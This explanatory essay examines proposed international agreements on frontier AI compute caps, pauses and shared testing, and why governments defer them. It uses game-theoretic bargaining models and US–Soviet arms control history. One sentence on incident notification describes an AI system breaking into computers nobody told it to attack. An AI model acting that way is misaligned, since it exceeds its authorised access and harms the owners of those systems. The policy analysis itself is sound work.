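# Agreements on frontier AI training compute and evaluation, and why parties put them off

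## What an agreement would cover and why a party might put it off

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Companies in the United States and China build most of them. Since at least 2023, people have called for joint limits on how fast these models improve, and by the autumn of 2026 the heads of AI companies and of governments were discussing limits too. Many of them say they would accept an agreement under some conditions, but few have signed anything binding. Some may not want an agreement, whatever they say in public. Others may want one and believe they would gain from it today, but hold back because they expect to do better by signing later.

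### The kinds of agreement and the parties

Developers train a model by having computers adjust billions of numbers inside it until its output fits a large set of examples. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would need about 32 years to perform 10²⁴ of them, and a thousand such chips would need less than two weeks. Treaty drafters like this measure because a very large training run takes thousands of expensive chips, which inspectors can count.

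One kind of agreement is a cap on the compute used in training runs. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants the world to hold off building superintelligent AI, propose one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Their treaty would forbid any run above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. It would have ruled out the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. A compute cap slows progress without stopping it. Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that better data and algorithms would continue to improve models trained below the limit.

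A mutual pause goes further by requiring all parties to stop developing new capabilities, though they may continue safety research. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) finds in a formal model of two countries that such a pause benefits both but still leaves each with a reason to advance in secret.

Other agreements do not limit the speed of development. Under incident notification, each party warns the others when an AI system causes serious trouble, for instance by breaking into computers that nobody told it to attack. Shared testing concerns evaluation, the structured testing of a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour. Parties can exchange their methods or, more ambitiously, test one another's models. The United States and China have so far agreed on an alert channel and expect to compare testing methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay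 clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). They have also promised "joint guardrails" without giving details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

A limit on development depends most on the United States and China. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if only the two countries paused, somebody else would probably catch up in a couple of years. Other states therefore have to join at some point, and Finke assumes a treaty among China and the members of NATO. The companies could also agree among themselves. Like the states, each company can slow its own work but not that of the others, as Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) observe in *Who Can Say No?*.

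### The Prisoner's Dilemma, and what it leaves out

Commentators often compare this situation to the Prisoner's Dilemma, as in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. In that game, each of two players does better by breaking an agreement, whatever the other does, but both do better if both keep it than if both break it. The table gives invented payoffs for one year of a limit on AI development, with party A's payoff first.

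| | B keeps the limit | B advances in secret |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the limit** | 2, 2 | −3, 3 |
| **A advances in secret** | 3, −3 | 0, 0 |

If B keeps the limit, A gets 3 by advancing and 2 by keeping it. If B advances, A gets 0 by advancing too and −3 by keeping the limit. Advancing is better for A in both cases, and the same reasoning applies to B. Both therefore advance and get 0, when they could have had 2 each by keeping the limit.

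Repetition can change this. Suppose the two play every year and B stops cooperating for good once it catches A cheating. A then gains 1 extra for each year of undetected cheating and loses 2 for every year afterwards. For anyone who cares about the later years, cheating is a bad choice if B needs only a year to notice, but it may be a good one if B needs ten. With frontier AI, a long enough secret advance might also settle the contest and leave the victim unable to punish the cheater.

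In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, the political scientist James Fearon (1998) argues that the Prisoner's Dilemma captures only part of the problem of international cooperation. The game has one cooperative outcome, but negotiators must choose among many possible treaties before anyone can keep or break one.

That choice is the bargaining problem. The parties would each prefer any of several agreements to none, but they rank those agreements differently. American export controls, which keep the most advanced AI chips out of China, are an example. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* describes them as the biggest single constraint on Chinese AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026), the head of the AI company Anthropic, wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety and keep the controls.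 A Chinese negotiator would presumably prefer coordination without the controls. Both might prefer either version to no agreement, and they could still argue for years over which to sign.

Once an agreement is in force, each party could gain in the short run by cheating. This enforcement problem is the part that the table describes well. Fearon argues that it also affects the negotiations. If governments expect every version of a treaty to be unenforceable, they have no reason to bargain seriously, and may as well hold out for ever or sign without intending to comply. Doubts about inspection can therefore prevent serious talks even when both governments like the aim.

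The commitment problem is that a party cannot credibly promise today how it will act once its power or interests have changed. If China accepted a limit that favoured the United States and the Chinese chip industry caught up ten years later, a new Chinese government could ask for better terms and threaten to leave, even if China had never cheated. American negotiators who foresee this will value the original promise less, however sincere it is, and no court can hold the two states to it.

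### Deferral, rejection and the reasons to wait

A party defers an agreement when it puts it off but would accept it under some conditions. It rejects an agreement when it has no such conditions, or none that the others could meet. One person can do both. Amodei, for example, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but favours slowing it down, with international coordination where possible.

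It is hard for outsiders to tell whether a party is rejecting an agreement or deferring it. The Council on Foreign Relations analysis reports that leading Chinese military strategists regard arms control as a struggle in which great powers protect their advantages. If Beijing sees every arms control proposal this way, it will reject any limit that Washington proposes. If it objects only to limits that would keep China in second place, it is deferring and might accept different terms. Negotiators also have reason to bluff, either by setting conditions nobody will meet when they want no agreement or by pretending to be indifferent when they are ready to sign.

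A party that really is deferring may have any of these reasons, and often several together:

- It may hope for better terms. Each side then waits for the other to concede while both bear the costs of delay, a contest that theorists call a war of attrition.
- It may expect to grow stronger. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) holds that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China, and that talks with China go best from a large advantage. Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit?* (2026) describes Chinese models as almost level with American ones, which gives Beijing grounds for the opposite expectation.
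- It may think verification immature. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judged that most of the methods they surveyed needed years of research. They also thought the science of evaluation too young to confirm many important properties of a model, even when inspectors could be sure that they had the right model in front of them.
- It may be unsure how large the risk is, or what a delay would achieve. A pause "made little sense" in 2023, in the view of Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling strong ones.
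- Its leaders may lack support at home. An analysis in Lawfare expects American negotiators to carry the pressures of an open democratic debate into any talks, and Chinese negotiators to arrive with a more unified position. Axios adds that roughly 40% of the stock market now depends on the story of AI growth.
- It may want others to move first. A company that pauses alone could lose years of work and its place at the frontier while the world becomes no safer, as Rosenbacke and colleagues put it.

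Anthropic's argument deserves some caution because the company sells models that compete with the Chinese ones it wants to hold back. The argument could still be correct, but a Chinese developer can make the same argument with the sides reversed.

### A rule for waiting

Whether waiting is reasonable depends on four quantities. Let V be the value to a party of a deal today, V′ the value it expects from a deal later, q the chance that no deal is possible by then, and k the cost of the delay. If having no deal is worth 0, the party should sign now if

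V ≥ (1 − q)V′ − k.

The right-hand side is the value of the later deal, reduced by the chance of losing it and by the harm from waiting. Fearon gives two reasons why delay hurts the parties in international bargaining. They go without the benefits of an agreement in the meantime, which is roughly k, and one of them may break off the talks, which is roughly q. V has to be the deal's benefits minus its drawbacks. Scher and colleagues concede that their own treaty would mean giving up the American lead and some useful AI, and that inspections might leak secrets.

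An invented example shows how the rule works. A deal today gives each of two sides 10, the value of five years of kept promises at the rates in the table above. No deal gives each side 0. Each side expects to be stronger in a year and to get 14 of the total of 20 then. With k = 1 and q = 0.2, each expects 0.8 × 14 − 1 = 10.2 from waiting, which is slightly more than 10, so each waits.

The two sides cannot both be right, because 14 and 14 make 28 and there are only 20 to share. However the later deal divides the 20, waiting gives the two sides an average of 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7 each, compared with the 10 they could each have had by signing today. If one side has judged correctly and would take 14, leaving 6 for the other, waiting is worth 10.2 to the stronger side, which is 0.2 more than signing today. It is worth 3.8 to the weaker side, which is 6.2 less.

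A more generous offer would not have rescued the deal. Each side wants at least 10.2 to sign today, which makes 20.4 between them, and the deal is worth 20. Had they agreed on who was going to be stronger, they could have settled at once on 12 and 8, which beats 10.2 and 3.8 for both. So the obstacle in this example is the clash between two optimistic forecasts, more than the shift in power itself. (The shift would still cause trouble later. A side that accepted 12 and then grew strong enough to demand 14 would be tempted to reopen the terms, and that is the commitment problem again.)

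If q rises to 0.4, each side expects 0.6 × 14 − 1 = 7.4 from waiting, so it signs. Both sides now believe that the chance to sign may disappear, though they are as optimistic as before about their own future strength. In this example, a q of about 0.21 is enough to make them sign.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that having no deal is worth 0. A side that expects to win an unrestrained race might value having no deal at 8. With q = 0.4, waiting is then worth 7.4 + 0.4 × 8 = 10.6, so this side waits after all.

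There are reasons to think that q is substantial for frontier AI and grows with time. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) warns that the compute a dangerous model requires may fall, which would let more actors break an agreement and make enforcement harder. Scher and colleagues add that chips may spread more widely and that AI may speed up its own development. Both groups want an agreement, and they offer arguments about the direction of q but no estimate of its size.

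A deal that is out of reach now may also become possible later. A secure processor could sit beside an AI chip and check what the chip is doing. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years, and then fit it to existing chips. A party that waits for such a device needs it to arrive before dangerous training runs become small enough to escape it.

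## US–Soviet arms control, 1955 to 1972: holding out for better terms

American and Soviet diplomats argued over nuclear weapons from 1946 onwards, but their governments did not agree to limit their missiles until 1972. Fearon builds a formal model of how two states can put off a deal that both want, and applies it to this history. In the model, the more two governments care about the future, the more easily they can keep an agreement, but the longer they may take to reach one.

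### Two deals and a contest of patience

Fearon places every possible deal on a line from 0 to 1. A deal at point z is worth z a year to state 1 and 1 − z a year to state 2. Only two deals, x and y, are on offer, and x is higher, so state 1 prefers x and state 2 prefers y. Both states would take either deal over no deal.

The states first fight a war of attrition over which deal to adopt. Each year without a deal, state 1 loses c₁ and state 2 loses c₂, and the state that gives in first accepts the deal the other prefers. Fearon counts the state that loses less from going without an agreement as the more powerful.

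Once they have settled on a deal z, they play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with these yearly payoffs, state 1's first:

| | State 2 keeps the deal | State 2 cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **State 1 keeps the deal** | z, 1 − z | −b, a |
| **State 1 cheats** | a, −b | −c₁, −c₂ |

A state gains a by cheating a partner who complies, and a is greater than 1, the most any deal can yield. The cheated partner's loss, b, is worse than c₁ or c₂. The detection lag Δ is the time a state needs to notice cheating and respond. The discount rate r measures impatience, so at r = 0.1 a payoff a year away counts for about 10% less than the same payoff today.

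Fearon assumes that one detected breach ends cooperation for good. State 1 can then collect z for ever by complying, or collect a until state 2 notices and lose c₁ a year from then on. It complies if

z/r ≥ (1/r)[a(1 − e^(−rΔ)) − c₁e^(−rΔ)],

which simplifies to

rΔ ≤ ln((a + c₁)/(a − z)),

where ln is the natural logarithm. State 2 receives 1 − z instead of z, so its condition is

rΔ ≤ ln((a + c₂)/(a − (1 − z))).

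A deal is enforceable if both conditions hold. This is easier when cheating is detected quickly, the states are patient, and both would lose a lot without a deal. Lopsided deals are fragile because the side with the smaller share has more reason to cheat. Suppose a = 2, r = 0.1 and each state loses only 0.2 a year without a deal. A deal that gives one side everything then survives only if each state can catch the other within about 11 months, while an even split survives a lag of almost four years.

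If neither x nor y is enforceable, serious bargaining is pointless, and if only one is, the states have no choice to make. If both are enforceable, the state that outlasts the other gains the difference between the deals, x − y, every year from then on, which is worth (x − y)/r today. State 1 loses y + c₁ for each year it waits, because it bears the cost c₁ of having no deal and forgoes the y it could have had by giving in.

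Fearon looks for an equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither state can improve on by itself. In the equilibria that involve delay, neither state knows when the other will give in. Each concedes at a steady rate that leaves the other indifferent between conceding and waiting. If they do not settle at once, the average time to agreement is

(x − y)/(r[1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)]).

If x = 1, y = 0 and each year of waiting costs each state 5, the prize is worth 10 at r = 0.1. Waiting is then worthwhile only if the other side concedes at a rate of at least 0.5 a year. If both states concede at exactly that rate, the first concession comes after one year on average. At r = 0.02, the prize is worth 50, so a rate of 0.1 a year is enough to keep each side waiting, and the average delay is five years. The table adds the enforcement side, again with a = 2.

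| | r = 0.1 | r = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of winning the better deal | 10 | 50 |
| Average delay before agreement | 1 year | 5 years |
| Chance of agreement within a year | 63% | 18% |
| Longest detection lag at which either deal holds | 12.5 years | 63 years |

The patient states could keep either deal even if each needed decades to catch the other cheating, but they spend five times as long as the less patient states bargaining over which one to sign. Detection can be this slow because having no deal is very bad for the states in this example. These are the longest average delays the model allows for such states. In its other equilibria, one side may concede immediately, and the average wait is shorter.

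### Holding out as a signal

The assumption so far has been that each state knows exactly how much the other suffers from having no deal. This is implausible, and it has the perverse consequence that the more a state suffers, the sooner its rival gives in.

Fearon's second version removes this oddity. Each state knows its own cost c, but knows only that the other's lies somewhere between 1 and 2, with every value equally likely. The deals are again x = 1 and y = 0. In equilibrium a state with cost c holds out until time

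t(c) = (1/r) ln(c/(2(c − 1))).

At r = 0.1, a state that suffers the most from having no agreement, rated 2 in the model, concedes at once. One rated 1.5 waits about four years, and one rated 1.1 waits about seventeen. Holding out is therefore better proof of strength than claiming to be comfortable without an agreement, because a state that is really suffering would concede sooner.

On Fearon's assumptions, the average delay in this version is (1 − ln 2)/r, or about three years at r = 0.1 and fifteen at r = 0.02, because talks end when the first side gives up. Fearon instead gives (ln 8 − 1)/r, roughly 1/r, which is the average time at which the more stubborn side would have given up. The correction doesn't change the conclusion, because the delay is still inversely proportional to r.

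In the model, states reach a deal sooner when it will matter only for a limited time, because they gain less by holding out for better terms. This is one argument for giving AI agreements a fixed term. It also suggests that two governments that expect AI to settle the balance of power within five years should not spend three of those years bargaining. However, they would also have less to lose by cheating, because fewer years of cooperation would be at stake.

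A deadline can have a similar effect if negotiators believe in it. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, negotiators made the key concessions in May 1967, just before the American side's authority from Congress ran out. In the later Uruguay Round, the United States and the European Community let such deadlines pass and kept waiting for each other to give way on farm subsidies.

### Dulles's bet in 1955

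Fearon sees little sign that American or Soviet leaders in the 1950s thought the other side too impatient or unstable to keep a deal. In the model's terms, r was low, which implies that the two governments would bargain hard if they could check compliance.

In a June 1955 memo, US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles argued for waiting because the Soviet bloc was too poor to keep pace with American arms production forever. He thought America's greater military potential gave it its best bargaining power, which "should not be cheaply relinquished". Fearon reads this as the reasoning of a war of attrition, in which the United States would bear the cost of the arms race because the Soviets would have to back down first and the eventual terms would repay that cost.

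In May, President Eisenhower's adviser on disarmament, Harold Stassen, presented a plan to stabilise the means of delivering nuclear weapons and to inspect them to guard against surprise attack. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 250th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955), Eisenhower worried that if the ideas Washington was considering leaked, Moscow would treat them as its minimum and press for more.

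Dulles had some grounds for his bet. In July he told the same council that the Soviets might seriously want to cut the burden of arms in order to produce more consumer goods. But the government's own forecasts partly weakened the case for waiting, because the Soviet Union could bear that burden for longer as its economy caught up. A policy paper from the period, since published by the State Department, contained a forecast that American productive capacity would still be more than twice the Soviet Union's in 1959, but that the Soviet economy would grow considerably faster.

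Eight years later Moscow had not conceded. The State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–4–63*, written in March 1963, judged that Soviet leaders saw their forces as inferior to America's and were far from willing to accept that position. The Soviet state collapsed in 1991, so Dulles may have been right that its economy would fail first, but that was 36 years after the memo, and in the meantime both countries had paid for an arms race and risked nuclear war. Nobody knows what terms were possible in 1955, so the record does not prove that waiting was a mistake. It does show that a government can badly misjudge how long it will have to wait, even when it is right about the other side's weakness.

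### Open Skies

At a summit in Geneva on 21 July 1955, Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's aircraft fly over their territory, so that each could see that the other was not preparing for war. The proposal, known as Open Skies, is the one failure among the three case studies in *Working with the Adversary* (2023), by the American defence research organisation CNA.

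Better monitoring would have shortened the delay in detecting violations and made deeper agreements enforceable. But on Fearon's account, Dulles supported the proposal because it would relieve pressure from allies and the public for arms control while the United States ran an arms race in which it was doing well.

The terms also favored the United States. American society was open, so Soviet agents could already locate its military sites easily. *U.S. Arms Control Policy under Eisenhower*, a historical appendix, quotes Eisenhower as saying that the flights "would undoubtedly benefit us more than the Russians". General Curtis LeMay, who commanded the American bombers, thought he could launch a surprise attack no matter how much overflight there was.

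Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet party leader, told Eisenhower in Geneva that Open Skies was mainly propaganda, and asked him to accept a Soviet inspection plan of 10 May instead. According to Eisenhower's account in the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 256th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955), he offered to accept the Soviet plan if the Soviets accepted his, and Khrushchev left without answering. At that council meeting, Dulles called Open Skies a serious way to begin disarmament and urged his colleagues not to treat it as a stunt. So the motives were more mixed than Fearon's summary suggests. That November the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, said his government would consider aerial photography in the concluding stage of disarmament, while Washington wanted it at the start. By then the dispute was partly about the order of the steps, which is a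 bargaining problem.

### Did Washington want any deal?

Evangelista (1990) interprets the same events differently in *Cooperation Theory and Disarmament Negotiations in the 1950s*. The two sides had nearly agreed on the main terms of a treaty by May 1955, but declassified documents indicate that the United States did not want one. Evangelista calls this Deadlock, a game in which at least one player prefers no deal to any deal the other would accept. On this reading, American officials were rejecting arms control while pretending only to defer it.

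In the State Department's *Memorandum by the Joint Chiefs of Staff to the Secretary of Defense* (1954), the heads of the American armed forces thought it "most unrealistic" to expect any agreement with Moscow that would not seriously harm American security. *U.S. Arms Control Policy under Eisenhower* adds that American war plans assumed the United States might have to strike first, and hard enough to prevent a massive nuclear reply. Such a strike required clear superiority, while the Soviets would insist on parity. If both demands were firm, no treaty could have satisfied both sides.

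Fearon answers that Deadlock may describe the arms talks taken alone, but that Eisenhower and Dulles saw the talks as part of a larger contest. In his account, they thought the arms race was costly and were holding out for a better settlement of the Cold War as a whole. Evangelista agrees that they saw the race as costly, but argues that the Joint Chiefs did not and could block concessions. Fearon replies that the chiefs had no formal veto, though their testimony to Congress could sometimes have the same effect. He concedes that if Eisenhower could not have overruled them, their opposition would have stopped a deal even if Dulles had not been holding out.

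The two readings are hard to separate on the evidence of 1955 alone, because a government that rejects every deal and one that is waiting for a much better deal both turn down what is on the table. Dulles's word "cheaply" does imply that he had a price. Later documents make deferral look more likely:

- In the State Department's *Memorandum of a Conversation, Department of State* (1957), Stassen argued that a limited first agreement would serve American aims without an unacceptable price.
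- The same year the American delegation told the Soviets that it had authority to "meet half-way" the proposals of the other parties, according to a memorandum that the State Department has published.
- Dulles, in *Memorandum of Conversation Between Stassen and John Foster Dulles*, admitted that some American terms favoured the United States, and explained that negotiators needed "some ground to give".

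Leaving room for concessions in an opening bid makes sense only for someone who might eventually settle. In another memo, Dulles asked to plan when Washington should announce one concession, its acceptance of an inspected halt to nuclear tests, so that the announcement would most strengthen the US bargaining position at a summit.

In *Letter From John Foster Dulles to Eisenhower*, Dulles doubted that the two governments could work out a complicated formal agreement, but thought that they might slow the arms race without one, through separate, parallel acts. He believed the United States had some margin to do this safely.

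Evangelista's strongest point may be about domestic coalitions. Stassen wanted a limited deal, Dulles wanted a better one, and the Joint Chiefs distrusted any deal they thought possible. Fearon's model treats them as a single player with a single cost of delay, but better Soviet terms might have won over Dulles without persuading the Joint Chiefs.

### Inspectors, test bans and satellites

The other obstacle was monitoring. The Truman and Eisenhower administrations held that nobody could enforce disarmament without inspectors on the ground, and the Soviets refused to admit inspectors because they expected them to spy. When the American diplomat Averell Harriman denied that they would, Khrushchev compared the inspectors to a mouse in a room with a piece of cheese, saying nobody could stop the mouse from taking it. Washington had no convincing way to promise that inspectors would not spy. This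 commitment problem ruled out inspections, the usual remedy for an enforcement problem.

The United States and the Soviet Union observed a moratorium on nuclear testing from 1958 to 1961, which CNA classes as a partial success that later failed. By July 1963 they had also spent six years negotiating a ban on all tests. They disagreed mainly about how many on-site inspections the Soviets would allow and how the inspectors would work.

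The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 avoided the inspection dispute by banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. Each side could easily detect an atmospheric test by the other and respond with its own. In the model's terms, the negotiators had chosen the part of the problem where Δ was already small. President Kennedy, and probably Khrushchev, saw the treaty as less than they wanted but better than nothing. The inspection dispute had delayed them for years, even though they could have signed this partial ban without settling it.

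From the early 1960s, reconnaissance satellites let each government photograph the other's missile sites without sending anyone across the border. This made serious bargaining possible in the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), which in 1972 produced limits on missile defences and on new offensive missiles. The treaty's term for the satellites is "national technical means" of verification.

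Once cheating was easier to detect, the parties argued over how many missile defence systems each could have and where, and above all over which offensive missiles to count and at what relative levels. Some American senators and military leaders still questioned whether the United States could verify the treaty, but Fearon thinks the military's objections were often a cover for disliking the terms, as they had been in the 1950s. Complaints about verification are therefore weak evidence of what a party is waiting for. One test is whether the complaints lessen when monitoring improves.

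The SALT I talks became serious only after satellites had made enforcement feasible. A historian who read only the record of those talks would find long disputes about terms and little fear of cheating, and might wrongly conclude that enforcement hardly matters. Fearon calls this a selection effect, because the negotiations available for study are mostly those whose monitoring problems the parties already expected to solve. Where parties expect no solution, he predicts that they will discuss how to make monitoring work, sign vague agreements for political show, or not talk at all. The same effect may be present even among signed treaties, since states can choose shallow commitments that they know they can enforce.

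Fearon's remedy is to study a whole issue over many years and ask whether leaders were unhappy about the deals they had to forgo. If enforcement had been the main barrier in the 1950s, Dulles should have been eager for better inspection to allow deeper disarmament. He mostly was not, and Fearon concludes that disagreement over terms was the larger obstacle, though monitoring was also a real one before satellites.

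### Where the model may fail

The most restrictive assumption is that only two deals exist, since real negotiators can usually split the difference. In the standard model of alternating offers, where each side knows what the other wants, they agree immediately at any discount rate. Some models with private information reverse Fearon's result, so that agreement comes faster as delay does less harm, but only under special conditions, such as one side making all the offers. In others, the two sides still hold out against each other, because a tough negotiator has to wait to prove that it is tough. Fearon concludes that bargaining theory gives no clear answer here.

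Parties still have private information when they have more deals to choose from. *Causes of War* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2024) finds that no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace when the sides have different information about the balance of power. Two governments negotiating over AI might also disagree about who is ahead, and neither would want to open its laboratories to settle the question.

The evidence for the model is also thin, because Fearon cannot measure how much Eisenhower or Khrushchev discounted the future. He uses the expected life of an agreement as a rough substitute. Border disputes and civil wars, where a settlement should last for generations, often drag on. Governments tend to agree quickly on short-lived matters, such as a joint intervention in currency markets. This pattern fits the model, but a border may be harder to settle simply because people care more about it.

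The enforcement condition also assumes that a cheated state can still retaliate once it notices the breach. Fearon observes that this assumption can fail in a civil war, where one faction may use a single breach to disable its opponents permanently. The patience that sustains an arms treaty would give much less protection against a breach of that kind, such as a decisive secret advance in AI.

Finally, the model keeps c₁ and c₂ fixed, although the power of the two states changed. According to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume III*, a panel of advisers reported to Eisenhower in November 1957 that the American strategic position would be strongest over the next two to three years. If the panel was right, those were the best years for the United States to trade that strength for a treaty. With c₁ and c₂ fixed, the model cannot represent that opportunity, or the temptation in 1972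 to leave multiple warheads out of the limits while the United States was ahead in them.

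## The atomic bomb in 1946 and multiple warheads in 1972: when one side is ahead

A government that is ahead in a new weapon can try to trade its lead for a treaty before its rivals catch up. The United States seemed to have this opportunity in 1946, when no other country had an atomic bomb, and again around 1970, when only American missiles could carry several warheads to separate targets. It got no treaty limiting either advantage before the Soviet Union caught up. One possible reason is the commitment problem, which is that a weak rival may not keep its promises once it grows strong.

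### Why a lead is hard to sell

Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) shows how this problem can cause a war between two states that agree about their relative strength, understand each other's aims and would both like to avoid the losses of fighting. The declining state attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, even if it never expects its rival to attack.

In an invented example, a leader and a challenger have 10 units to divide each year for two years. Either can start a war, which destroys a tenth of everything still to be divided and gives the rest to the winner. A war this year would leave 18 of the 20 units, and the leader would have an 80% chance of winning. Fighting now is therefore worth 0.8 × 18 = 14.4 to the leader and 0.2 × 18 = 3.6 to the challenger. Peace preserves all 20 units, so agreement creates a surplus of 2.

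Next year the challenger will have the 80% chance of winning. It could then get 0.8 × 9 = 7.2 by fighting, so it will accept nothing less. The most the leader can get from peace is all 10 this year and 2.8 next year, for a total of 12.8. That is less than the 14.4 it can expect from fighting now, so it fights.

Both sides would have preferred a deal that gave the leader 15 over the two years and the challenger 5. The challenger could promise this, but 5 of the leader's 15 would be due next year, when the challenger would no longer have any reason to hand it over. The table compares this case with one in which the challenger's chance of winning rises only to 50%.

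| | Rises to 50% | Rises to 80% |
|---|---|---|
| What the challenger can get by fighting next year | 4.5 | 7.2 |
| Increase over the 3.6 it can get by fighting now | 0.9 | 3.6 |
| Surplus from agreement | 2 | 2 |
| Most the leader can get from peace | 15.5 | 12.8 |
| What the leader can get by fighting now | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| Outcome | Deal | War |

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives the general rule. Let M₁ and M₂ be what the challenger and the leader can each secure by fighting now, M₁′ what the challenger can secure by fighting in the next period, B the value of everything there is to divide, and δ the weight both sides give to the next period compared with this one. Bargaining fails if

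δM₁′ − M₁ > B − (M₁ + M₂).

The left side is the shift in power and the right side is the surplus from agreement. In the example, δ is 1, and 3.6 is more than 2.

Better information would not help these two states, because they already share the same forecast, and that forecast is why they fight. Fearon observes that a rising state, such as the challenger here, can have an incentive to give up some of its future strength, because doing so may prevent an attack.

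Sometimes a concession itself shifts power, as when a state hands over a mountain pass. Powell finds that small shifts of this kind need not stop the bargaining, but a large enough one will. If war destroys a tenth of what is at stake and both sides are patient, the chance of winning has to shift by at least 11 percentage points to stop it.

In arms talks, the side that is ahead can usually keep its weapon and build more, which is a milder option than war. The same calculation applies whenever doing so gets it more than its rival can credibly offer.

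### A laboratory test

In *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011), Tingley tested Fearon's version of the problem with student volunteers, who earned a dollar for each point they won. In each round, the rising player proposed how to split one point. If the other player refused, each lost 0.2 points and a lottery gave one of them the whole point in every remaining round. The rising player's chance of winning the lottery was 30% in the first round and 70% in all later ones. After each round, the computer decided at random whether play continued.

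The theory says that the declining player should refuse any first offer if

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the rising player's chances of winning before and after the shift, c is the cost of refusing and δ is now the chance of another round. Tingley set δ at 0.7 for 36 volunteers and at 0.3 for another 36. At 0.7, the lottery is worth about 2.1 points to the declining player, and even an offer of the whole first point leads to only about 1.6, so every offer should fail. At 0.3 the later rounds matter much less, and an offer of 0.73 should be enough.

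Each volunteer played everyone else in the session once, and then they repeated the whole series. In the first series, the volunteers refused about as often in the long games as in the short ones. In the second, they refused 63% of first offers in the long games and 51% in the short ones, a difference that could fairly easily be chance (p = 0.08). The difference was clearer for generous offers of 0.7 or more, of which they refused 61% in the long games and 35% in the short ones.

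This supports the direction of the theory more than its exact predictions, which were 100% and 0%. In the short games the average offer was only 0.63 even in the second series, so many of those refusals may have been sensible responses to low offers. Tingley also kept the shift in power the same throughout, so the experiment shows that a longer future makes a given shift harder to bargain over, but does not test whether people respond to larger shifts as Powell's rule predicts.

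### The atomic bomb: three plans and a dispute over sequence

In March 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson, the American under secretary of state, endorsed a plan to put atomic energy under international control. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer and a few other consultants had written it, with David Lilienthal as their chairman. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) reports that the consultants did not believe inspections alone could work. They wanted a United Nations authority to own all uranium mines and run every dangerous plant.

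The authority would spread its plants among many countries, so that no single country would be left with all of them if the arrangement broke down. This addressed the commitment problem by limiting what any country could gain from a collapse. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* explains that the plan deliberately left out punishments because they might have suggested that Washington distrusted Moscow.

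President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress liked, to present an American proposal. Baruch kept much of the plan but added swift punishment for violators, which no country could veto. Punishment had to be swift because, according to his speech in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), a country starting from nothing might need several years to make a bomb, but one that seized a plant on its own soil might need only 12 months. The plants meant to reassure every country would therefore also have shortened the warning of a breach.

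Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed to ban the bomb first.

| | Acheson–Lilienthal, March | Baruch, 14 June | Gromyko, 19 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps | Countries disclose and hand over their facilities in stages | The authority surveys the world's uranium and thorium | All parties renounce atomic weapons |
| American bombs | The US hands them over at the end, with no date for stopping production | The US stops production and disposes of its bombs once controls work | The US destroys them within three months |
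| Violations | Left open | Swift punishment, with no veto | National laws apply, and the veto stays |

Each government wanted the other to take the irreversible step first. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviets would have revealed their uranium supplies while the Americans kept their bombs. The Americans could then have walked out with valuable information after giving up very little, which Zaidi and Dafoe call a hidden American veto. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, complained that the Soviets had only two cards, American ignorance of their uranium and of their scientific progress. He said Baruch was asking to see both before deciding whether to play.

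Gromyko's plan shifted the risk to the United States. It would have had to destroy its bombs, its only atomic advantage, within three months, before anyone had set up a system to check whether the Soviets were building their own.

Smaller steps might have narrowed the gap. A State Department plan of December 1945 had let one stage begin before the previous one was complete. But some steps were hard to divide. Once the Soviets had shown foreigners where their atomic facilities were, they could not take the information back, and American bombers could use it. This is the kind of sudden shift in power that stops the bargaining in Powell's model.

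### What each side hoped to gain by waiting

American leaders wanted to keep the bomb as a deterrent against the much larger Soviet army while they sent their own troops home from Europe, and they hoped the monopoly would help them in diplomacy. Many also expected it to last. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, thought the Soviets lacked both the industry and the high-grade uranium to build a bomb quickly. One American war plan assumed the monopoly would probably last until 1956.

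Better forecasts were available. In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two of the government's senior science advisers, had warned that other countries could catch up within four years.

The Soviet leader, Joseph Stalin, also had good reason to wait. He had launched a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and it came closer to success with each month that the talks continued. The talks also gave Moscow a chance to criticise the American monopoly in public and to learn about the American programme. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) adds that the Baruch Plan might have locked in that monopoly, if only temporarily, just as Stalin was getting close to ending it.

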